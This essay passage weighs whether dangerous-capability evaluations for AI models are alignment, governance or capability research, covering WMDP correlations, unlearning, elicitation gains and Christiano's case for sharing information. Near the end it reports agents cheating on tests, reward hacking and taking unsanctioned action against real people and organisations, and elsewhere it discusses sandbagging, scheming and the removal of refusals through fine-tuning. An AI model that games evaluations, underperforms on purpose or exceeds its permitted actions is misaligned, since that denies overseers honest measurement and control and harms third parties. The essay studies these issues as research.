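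They accept that the fields overlap in places, and for their open problems they suggest two methods that alignment researchers also use. One is studying the model's internal mechanisms, which could make a failed test easier to interpret. The other is building "model organisms", simpler models that researchers deliberately give a known property, to see whether an evaluation detects it. Under this scheme, an interpretability experiment that improves a capability test would count as governance research, but the same experiment could count as alignment research if its purpose were to correct the model.

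*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) places evaluations inside alignment, which it divides into two phases that repeat in a cycle. In "forward alignment", developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In "backward alignment", people check how well the system is aligned in practice (assurance), govern its development and use, and revise the requirements for the next round of training. The survey's table of alignment research lists "extreme risk evaluations" under assurance and gives their primary objective as controllability, which means keeping a system's actions subject to human oversight and intervention.

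The argument for this classification depends on evaluation results being used in training. Suppose AISI finds that a model can attack a company's network. The developer might add a requirement that its models refuse to carry out such attacks for strangers, and train the next version to meet it. The evaluation would then have been a step in aligning that version. If the developer only restricted who could use the model, the finding would not affect training, although Ji and colleagues could still count the restriction as governance and therefore as part of alignment.

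Dangerous capability tests don't fit this scheme perfectly. Ji and colleagues describe assurance as assessing the alignment of trained systems, but they also say that dangerous capabilities "may not necessarily be misaligned in themselves". They place malicious use on the boundary of alignment, but add that a model that obeys a malicious user could count as unaligned with universally held human values. By that broader standard, the trial with novices in a biology laboratory could qualify. Otherwise, evaluations concerned with a model escaping human control, such as ARC Evals' replication tests, fit best.

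The two surveys disagree less about evaluations than about how much "alignment" covers. For Reuel and colleagues, calling a test governance work is a reason to distinguish it from alignment research, but Ji and colleagues count governance as one of the four parts of alignment. Citing Ji and colleagues' survey to show that METR does alignment research therefore implies that an official who enforces AI regulations does too. Both surveys classify work by its purpose and its place in a larger process. Their classifications are good evidence of how researchers use the words, but they can't show that an evaluation has ever helped anyone align a model.

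*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) divides research differently from both schemes, by what a researcher has to demonstrate. According to the paper, mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research must demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do, even by an adversary or under conditions the evaluation left out. For a safety claim, the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

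Capability evaluations can show that a model has an ability or claim that it lacks one. AISI did the first when it reported Mythos Preview's success on the simulated company network, much as a developer does when it announces a benchmark record. ARC Evals did the second when it reported that models seemed unable to replicate, a negative claim that takes far more evidence to support. Such claims only partly resemble alignment research, because the hazards in *Epistemic Norms* are behaviours. A model that could replicate but that nobody could ever induce to do so would meet the paper's standard, but a capability evaluation would record it as dangerous.

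### A separate budget

Open Philanthropy treated capability evaluations as a separate funding category from AI governance and technical AI safety, the two fields they are said to belong to. Its call for proposals on capability evaluations set an April 2025 deadline for expressions of interest, and it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. People with strong proposals that did not fit could apply instead to its calls on AI governance or technical AI safety.

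Open Philanthropy's reasons, however, came mostly from governance. Experts disagreed widely about how capable AI systems would become, and Open Philanthropy saw promise in policies that people could support whatever they expected. Its main example was the "if-then commitment", in which a developer agrees to take a specified action, such as improving security or pausing the training of more powerful models, if its systems reach a certain level of capability. Someone who thinks that level is decades away gives up little by accepting the commitment. But the commitment depends on accurately testing whether a system has reached that level, and Open Philanthropy worried that evaluations were not mature enough to do this.

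Open Philanthropy therefore asked for harder tests that could "rule in" a serious risk as well as rule it out. A high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm, whereas many existing tests were informative only when a model failed them. Tasks would probably have to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Open Philanthropy also preferred tests of specific dangerous capabilities, such as cyber-attacks, to tests of general precursors, such as programming. This preference matters to the charge that evaluators are doing capability research, because a general programming test is more useful than a cyber-attack test to a developer who only wants a better product.

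One group of capabilities on the foundation's list, those that would help a model undermine human oversight, comes close to alignment research. It includes persuasion, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances). The call treated scheming as a capability and left aside whether a model would be inclined to scheme. An alignment researcher worried about deceptive models would have good reason to want the same test. The call also invited work on sandbagging, in which a model selectively underperforms on an evaluation, and on whether further training could reliably counteract it. Testers need the answer to get trustworthy scores, as do alignment researchers trying to find out whether a model is hiding something.

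Testers were already using several benchmarks that the foundation had funded through its earlier call, in November 2023, to test leading models before release. AISI and its American counterpart, for instance, used Cybench, a set of cyber-security challenges, and LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, when they examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. This is a real result for a funder of measurement tools, but it does not show whether either developer changed a model because of the scores.

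Open Philanthropy recognized that the tests could do harm, and it invited projects on how to disclose results responsibly, including how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets", or scores that developers try to raise. It also asked how people could be confident that a high score on a dangerous capability evaluation justified meaningful action on safety. The criteria required applicants proposing a benchmark to tie it to a plausible route to global catastrophe, and to show that it was difficult and measured what it claimed to measure. They did not require applicants to explain how the results would help align a model.

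## How closely hazard scores follow general capability

Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangers to tests of general skills, which assumes that the two give different results. If the models that know most about weapons are also the most capable overall, a regulator may learn little from a test of weapons knowledge that an ordinary benchmark would not show. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to check any safety benchmark for this overlap. The title refers to presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. For example, a company that trains a larger model might advertise its higher score for "truthfulness" when the model has become better at answering questions of every kind.

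### The capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues start with a table *B* that has a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They used 12 benchmarks for language models, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. They rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. Then they apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights form a vector called the first principal component, or PC₁, and the weighted sum for model *i* is its capabilities score:

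Capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Interpreting this number as "capability" is reasonable because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This one component explained 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores across 26 chat models and 78.3% across 27 base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

Ren and colleagues then orient each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, and compute:

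Capabilities correlation = corr(capabilities score, safety score), taken across models

Here "corr" is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' rankings on the two scores. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1, or 100%, means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

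For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. They call a correlation low if it is below 40%, which is about two standard deviations below that average.

About half of the safety benchmarks examined in "Safetywashing" were closely tied to general capability. One was MT-Bench, which the paper classes as an alignment benchmark and which grades conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences. Its capabilities correlation was 78.7%, so a developer can raise a model's "alignment" score by making the model more capable. This counts against MT-Bench as a measure of alignment, at least in Christiano's sense, because a weak model that is trying to help but answers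 clumsily will get a low score.

### Weapons knowledge and the minus sign

Ren and colleagues measured weapons knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Specialists drew up threat models and then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer. Because the questions are public, the team removed sensitive material and asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or is a component of the most dangerous information. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon.

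More correct answers on WMDP mean more hazardous knowledge, so Ren and colleagues inverted the score. The results were strongly negative:

| WMDP subject | Capabilities correlation, chat models | Capabilities correlation, base models | Correlation with training computation, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −87.5% | −92.5% | −91.1% |
| Chemistry | −81.1% | −90.8% | −83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | −86.0% | −88.4% | −85.7% |

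Five of the chat models are enough to show where the minus sign comes from. Ren and colleagues calculated the capabilities scores below, but the WMDP accuracies are invented for illustration.

| Model | Capabilities score (rank) | Invented accuracy (rank) | Inverted accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 4.85 (1) | 70% (2) | 30% (4) |
| Llama-3 70B Instruct | 4.58 (2) | 72% (1) | 28% (5) |
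| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 1.10 (3) | 58% (3) | 42% (3) |
| Llama-2 7B Chat | −1.86 (4) | 45% (4) | 55% (2) |
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat | −7.56 (5) | 27% (5) | 73% (1) |

With plain accuracy, only the top two models change places, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With inverted accuracy, the squared differences are 9, 9, 0, 4 and 16, for a total of 38, and the correlation is 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. The models gave the same answers in both cases. Likewise, in the real data, a correlation of −87.5% for safety in biology is a correlation of +87.5% for hazardous knowledge.

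### Safe from safetywashing, but not distinct

Ren and colleagues conclude that benchmarks of weapons knowledge are generally "not prone to safetywashing". This is right for a developer that scales up its model, because the inverted score gets worse and can't be used to present the larger model as safer. But a developer with a weak model still gets a flattering score. In the example above, the model rated safest is the one that knows least about anything. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, point out a similar problem with AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks, which counts a failed attempt as safe.

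A benchmark that resists safetywashing may still mostly measure general capability. Ren and colleagues take a high positive correlation with general capability to indicate that a benchmark mostly measures it. A strongly negative correlation should indicate the same thing, since the sign depends only on which end of the scale counts as safe. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore ignore the sign when they test whether a benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests.

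WMDP's correlations are among the highest in the study in magnitude. Among the chat models, accuracy on the biology questions follows the capabilities score more closely than do 8 of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate that score, including MMLU, whose correlation is 83.2%. Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 77% for biology, 66% for chemistry and 74% for cybersecurity. The remaining variation could be noise or real information about particular hazards.

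The general capability of these models therefore roughly predicts how they rank on WMDP. This matters because developers use the benchmark to compare their models with others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, reports that its model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions is at or below that of comparable open models. If the 2024 pattern still holds, such a comparison mostly reflects the models' general capability.

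WMDP scores can still be useful in ways that a general index cannot. They can be compared with human experts' scores to gauge how much models know in absolute terms, which a correlation between ranks leaves out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the experts' accuracy as 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry, and uses these baselines, along with other measures, to set warning lines. Most of the models tested crossed the biology line. A model that scores far higher than its general capability would predict is also worth investigating, since its developer may have trained it on unusually hazardous material.

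A model with hazardous knowledge may not be dangerous in practice. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that WMDP mainly measures whether a model has acquired knowledge, not whether it can carry out a procedure. Some developers who use the benchmark agree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that higher accuracy on the chemistry questions does not alone show that a model can make chemical weapons. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that in Amazon's tests, Nova Premier had better theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity than Nova Pro, but practical hacking exercises showed no change in risk.

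The WMDP figures don't generalize to every test of dangerous abilities either. Ren and colleagues also ran CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, on the chat models. Its correlations with general capability ranged from −85.8% for the part that measures how often a model's suggestions are safe to +40.4% for a part that measures how often its responses are safe. Readers could not have predicted such a large difference from the WMDP figures, and neither part resembles AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers report the capabilities correlation of every new safety evaluation. This seems sensible for hazard tests too, provided that readers consider the correlation's size as well as its sign.

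### Removing the knowledge

Li and colleagues also intended WMDP to guide unlearning, which means removing certain knowledge from a trained model. The goal is to lower accuracy on WMDP while preserving accuracy on MMLU and other general tests. A user who gets past such a model's refusals should then find little that would help an attacker.

Their method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It first compares the activations produced by two prompts, one telling the model that it is a novice at, say, bioterrorism and one telling it that it is an expert:

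*h* = activations(novice) − activations(expert)

Further training then minimizes a total penalty, *L* = *L*(forget) + *α* *L*(retain). The forget term applies to hazardous text and penalizes activations that differ from the original ones plus a multiple of *h*, which pushes the model towards the novice. The retain term applies to harmless text from Wikipedia and penalizes any departure from the original activations. The coefficient *α* sets how much weight to give to preserving the model's other abilities.

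Li and colleagues tested the unlearning method CUT on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. LLMU, an older unlearning method, left biology accuracy at 59.5% but cut MMLU accuracy to 45.2%, so it damaged the model's general ability without removing much of the hazardous knowledge. CUT also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which defenders need as much as attackers.

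After unlearning with CUT, Zephyr-7B had almost the same general knowledge as before but could do little better than guess on WMDP. Developers can therefore separate general knowledge from WMDP scores, even though the two are closely linked across ordinary models. Li and colleagues also tested the models on 122 biology questions that they had considered too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning, so the method had not merely suppressed answers to the published set.

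In this case, a hazard test helped researchers make a model safer without much loss of capability, which is differential progress. This work still falls outside Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, since unlearning changes only what the model knows. Researchers still use WMDP this way. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, evaluates its unlearning method by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU.

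Researchers can therefore use the same questions to measure the growth of hazardous knowledge from one model to the next or its removal from a single model. Ren and colleagues describe a similar case with the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The score may isolate that property when researchers compare techniques on one model, but across different chat models its correlation with accuracy is 95.5%. They doubt that researchers would keep to a rule of holding the model constant once a benchmark became popular, because researchers have abandoned such rules before. Researchers using WMDP are less tempted to break the rule, since switching to a more capable model would usually make the result look worse.

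### How far the 2024 figures apply to newer models

All 26 chat models in the correlations were open models from 2024 or earlier, and eight were versions of Qwen-1.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters. The largest of these probably beats the smallest at almost everything, so a sample like this tends to produce high correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and its other analyses use newer models, but their spread of release dates creates a similar problem. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warned that models released years apart will rank similarly on nearly any test. WMDP scores might therefore follow general capability less closely among the best current models, which a regulator most needs to tell apart.

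Recent factor analyses still find one dominant dimension, though the share of variance it explains depends on the data. It explains about half the variance in Epoch AI's collection and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the share at 90% for a core of five benchmarks, but also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. However, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared between benchmarks, so errors specific to one benchmark, such as those caused by its required answer format, can distort the estimate of capability. These analyses support using a general index, but they cover ordinary capability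 benchmarks and don't update the WMDP figures.

Desai and colleagues come closer to repeating the safetywashing study, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlate only weakly. Capability benchmarks correlate about as strongly across different abilities as within the same one. "Capability" therefore behaves more like a single quantity than "safety" does, and a hazard score that follows capability may reveal little about whether a model refuses harmful requests.

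Wang and colleagues show how much the choice of models can matter. In their first seven models, those that were better at recognizing harmless behaviour by an agent seemed to do worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. WMDP's correlations are unlikely to vanish in the same way, though their exact size is not very reliable. They are stronger and based on more models, and Wang and colleagues were studying behaviour, which depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

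### Correlation and the effects of research

The figure of 87.5% does not show that research on hazards is capability research, because it describes differences between models without explaining what caused them. The correlation would be just as high if the developers had never heard of the benchmark and had only trained larger models on more text. For the same reason, the conclusion that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing does not rule out that hazard research speeds up AI.

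Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why one dimension dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so raising it improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. The difference matters to evaluators because a developer could use their methods to train a better hacker. In a deep world, this would make the model more capable in general, while in a contingent world it would mainly make the model better at hacking.

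Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker dimension of its data. On this dimension, Anthropic's Claude models stand out as good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and mathematics, which fits the company's focus on programming agents. Unlearning results are also consistent with some separation between abilities, since CUT reduced hazardous knowledge with little loss of general knowledge. But removing an ability is not the reverse of acquiring it, and the experiment doesn't show what a model would gain from training towards a published hazard test. Researchers could find out whether evaluation research speeds up AI only by tracing what developers did with the evaluators' tasks and methods, and comparing it with what they would have built anyway.

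## Whether eliciting capabilities advances them

Elicitation is the part of an evaluation that most resembles a developer's own work. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do starts from the same model as a company that wants to sell a better agent, and can use the same methods. Whether the tester speeds up AI development depends on how much the tester adds to what developers already do, and on who can see those additions.

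### How testers raise a score

A tester usually begins with the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or showing it a few solved problems. The tester then adds tools, such as a web browser or a terminal in which the model can run code, and builds a scaffold, the software that gives the model the result of each action and lets it choose the next one. Some scaffolds are simple loops, while in others several copies of the model plan, act and rate one another's proposals. The tester can also let the model try repeatedly, or train it further on similar tasks (fine-tuning).

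Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, use a standard formula for the benefit of repeated attempts. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its first 10 attempts at AISI's simulated company network, so one attempt has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or about 71%, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The 71% figure applies to an attacker who can start again unnoticed. Wei and colleagues point out that many real systems change after a failed attempt, for example by locking an account, so an attacker may get only one attempt.

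Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare such methods by converting their benefits into training computation. They take a model trained with computation *C*, measure its score with the enhancement, and estimate the computation *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match it:

Compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

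Toolformer, a model that learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. Learning to use tools therefore improved Toolformer's results on those benchmarks more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of running the model |
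|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
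| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, they ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Enhancements also tend to help in one domain, as the InstructGPT figures show, whereas more training helps in almost all domains.

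### Matching the attacker

A low score is reassuring only if the people in the threat model could not get a much higher one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that the resources for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The review gives the developer 75% on this point, partly because the policy does not specify the resources it assumes those actors have.

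Testers have to try hardest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, because anyone can then retrain the model. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wei and colleagues used only eight processor-hours on high-end AI chips to raise an agent's score on a set of beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% of its starting level.

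Testers can also leave a margin for error. METR (2024) suggested adding one to cover capabilities that a developer, or someone who had stolen the model, might later elicit. Davidson and colleagues similarly proposed a "safety buffer", with protections that take effect below the capability level considered hazardous. But deciding how large the margin should be requires trying to elicit more from a model and measuring the gain.

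### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR did this with 195 tasks, ranging from small programming jobs to difficult factual questions. It had not designed them to test dangerous abilities. METR first ran the same simple agent on successive versions of GPT-4. The raw model succeeded about 5% of the time and the June 2023 release about 30%. METR put the gain from OpenAI's post-training (the training that turns a raw model into an assistant) at 26 percentage points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent produced about the same gain.

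METR then kept the June release and improved the agent around it, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. These changes raised the success rate by a further 8 points, to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

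OpenAI's training therefore added about three times as much as METR's engineering, though the true ratio could be higher or lower. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may exaggerate OpenAI's contribution. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface, which may have limited METR's contribution. Two public scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest agent, so adding software can lower a score.

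The survey by Davidson and colleagues found larger gains than METR did, but the results are compatible because evaluators have less to add once developers have made the easy improvements. The survey compared enhanced models with models that lacked the enhancement, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and use tools before METR began.

### Measurements since GPT-4

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. It measured time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither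 difference was significant. The products might do better in ordinary use, where a person often checks on the agent, than on METR's tasks, which agents do alone.

Scaffolds can matter more on other tasks. Pimpale and colleagues, cited in Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a programming benchmark with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Starace ran five newer models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

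The 28-point figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs are counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace had switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and leaving it on might have made up for a poor scaffold.

Extra computation can also raise scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers let models use many more tokens than usual and resubmit answers. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. On two software benchmarks, where the usual token limits were already large, the gain was at most 1.3 points. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

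Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. Attackers often get this feedback without being told because, as Wei and colleagues note, it is usually obvious when a break-in has worked.

The AISI researchers deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve. They recommend reporting a model's performance across a range of budgets. METR (2026) goes further with its "expenditure horizon", the amount of money that buys the same progress whether spent on an AI agent or on human labour. Neither approach gives developers a new way to build agents. The AISI researchers cite earlier reports by Anthropic, Meta and others of benefits from extra computation.

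### By-products and the evaluators' dilemma

Developers could use several by-products of elicitation, including the scaffolds. In November 2024, AISI offered a bounty for new scaffolds to help assess dangerous capabilities. A year later, AISI reported that scaffolding remained a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers can also train on tasks like those that evaluators describe in public.

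Evaluators also publish notes on why agents fail. METR noticed that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help when there was no user. These notes are in effect free bug reports for Anthropic and OpenAI, though both companies presumably have far more records of their own agents' mistakes than METR does.

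Critics argue that METR has to elicit capabilities as well as the best commercial engineers can, or it will miss abilities and make people feel safer than they are. But they also argue that keeping up with those engineers means competing with them in public, where any developer can copy the results.

Defenders reply that developers' own post-training adds far more capability than evaluators do. METR's experiment with GPT-4 and its 2026 comparison support this. METR's scaffolds did about as well as the commercial ones, so a company that copied them would have gained little on those tasks. Starace's results weaken the reply for other kinds of task, but he was comparing well-known designs that any developer could already try.

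This reply makes the other half of the dilemma harder to dismiss, because if most improvement comes from the next round of post-training, an evaluator's score may soon understate what the developer can do with the model. METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dealt with this by projecting the trend in time horizons six months ahead. METR also relied on information from OpenAI about training and elicitation. An evaluator that needs such information is unlikely to be far ahead of the developer at eliciting capabilities.

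### Hazards outside ordinary training

The defenders' reply is weakest for abilities that developers have no commercial reason to train. METR warned in 2024 that skills relevant to its threat models might be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimized for, which would leave more room for easy improvement. OpenAI tested this possibility before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computation but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods, which reward a model for successful attempts, to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cyber-attack.

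In biology, scores rose substantially on many benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to its access to a web browser, which it had learned to use better. The model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had prepared training data for that skill.

The training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. No other elicitation method the team tried improved the results by more than four percentage points.

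Removing refusals does not meaningfully advance AI, because the model already has the ability and the developer added the refusals. Training on hazardous tasks could create new ability, but in this case it created little. For cyber-attack ability in 2025, the developer's ordinary training therefore mattered far more than specialised elicitation, even when the developer did the eliciting. The biology result is less clear, because the team also reports some real increase in capability.

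Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the maximum, because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. The experiment is also old for this field. Models that could not complete a simulated network had little specialised skill to elicit, whereas Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack the following spring. Specialised training might add more to such a model, or it might add little because the developer has already trained it for similar work.

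### Christiano's defence of sharing information

Paul Christiano accepted that publishing evaluations might speed up AI, but argued that evaluators should publish more anyway. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) at the request of ARC Evals. The information he wanted shared included tasks, results, discussions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that evaluators could not easily separate from the results.

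Christiano argued in part that faster progress on agents now would mean slower progress later. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents turned out to matter, easy improvements would go unmade until investment rose, and AI would then advance abruptly. Making some of those improvements early leaves fewer for later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later. He also guessed that an extra day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers will have more relevant systems to study and will work harder on the risks.

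Let *r* be the number of days returned and *v* the value of a later day, measured in present days. The net value of accelerating by one day is then:

Net value = *r* × *v* − 1

| Days returned later (*r*) | Overall loss of time, in days | Net value if *v* = 2, in present days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |

At Christiano's central guess, the trade breaks even. He was sympathetic to estimates of *r* from 0 to 0.9, so the net value ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. The result is just as sensitive to *v*. If a later day is worth no more than a present one, the trade is a net loss at every value of *r* in his range. If a later day is worth three times as much, the trade is a net gain whenever *r* exceeds one third. Christiano called the sign of the net value ambiguous in one passage and probably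 positive in another. His figures support the more optimistic view only if a later day is worth more than two present ones, which he thought was often the case.

He strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately accelerating agents to improve safety, partly because capability researchers would make the same improvements themselves. He meant the calculation to show that accelerating agents is a much smaller downside of publication than it appears.

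By Christiano's reasoning, *r* is probably lower now. He says in a footnote that areas with little investment give back the most time because they can easily expand later, while areas with high investment tend to give back less than nothing. Agents are no longer neglected, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell them and tune scaffolds for them. At *r* = 0, all the acceleration is a loss. However, evaluators contribute a smaller share of progress when investment is heavy, so they cause less of the acceleration, even though each day of it may do more harm.

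Christiano also made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration, even when the information isn't particularly related to agents. Developers who underestimate a model are likely to take too few precautions, and governments respond to dangerous abilities only if they know about them. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce risk by tens of percent. People who build models already have a good idea of what those models can do, so publication mostly informs outsiders.

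He also doubted that progress depends much on any single discovery. Shevlane and colleagues' example of a missed ability was GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning. He noted that people discovered it independently several times within two months of the model's release, but that it did not spread because few people had access to the model and the method did not yet work very well. If that is typical, an evaluator who withholds a new prompting method delays it very little.

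With a benefit-to-harm ratio of 5, the harm from acceleration could be four times as large as Christiano supposed and still be smaller than the benefits. But he had no measurement of either, and most of the benefits he describes depend on developers and governments acting on what they learn.

### Whether agents became useful before they cheated

Christiano was especially relaxed about agents because he considered them an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In 2023 he thought they could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by means its designers did not want. Agents at the time used a language model's guesses about what people would do to take individual steps that a person would rate highly, and nobody had to train them to pursue a measurable goal.

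The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating when gpt-oss used its browser to work on hacking puzzles, but they had blocked the websites that contained solutions. By February 2026, METR was running an automated cheating detector on every attempt in its comparison of scaffolds and manually reviewing whatever it flagged. AISI's finding that all five models cheated and the break-in at Hugging Face also date from 2026. That year, AISI also disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

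Coding agents were already useful before the incidents of 2026, so Christiano's prediction was partly right. But METR observes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check their work. If human-level usefulness means doing a skilled person's job without such checks, serious reward hacking appears to have come first, or at least at the same time.

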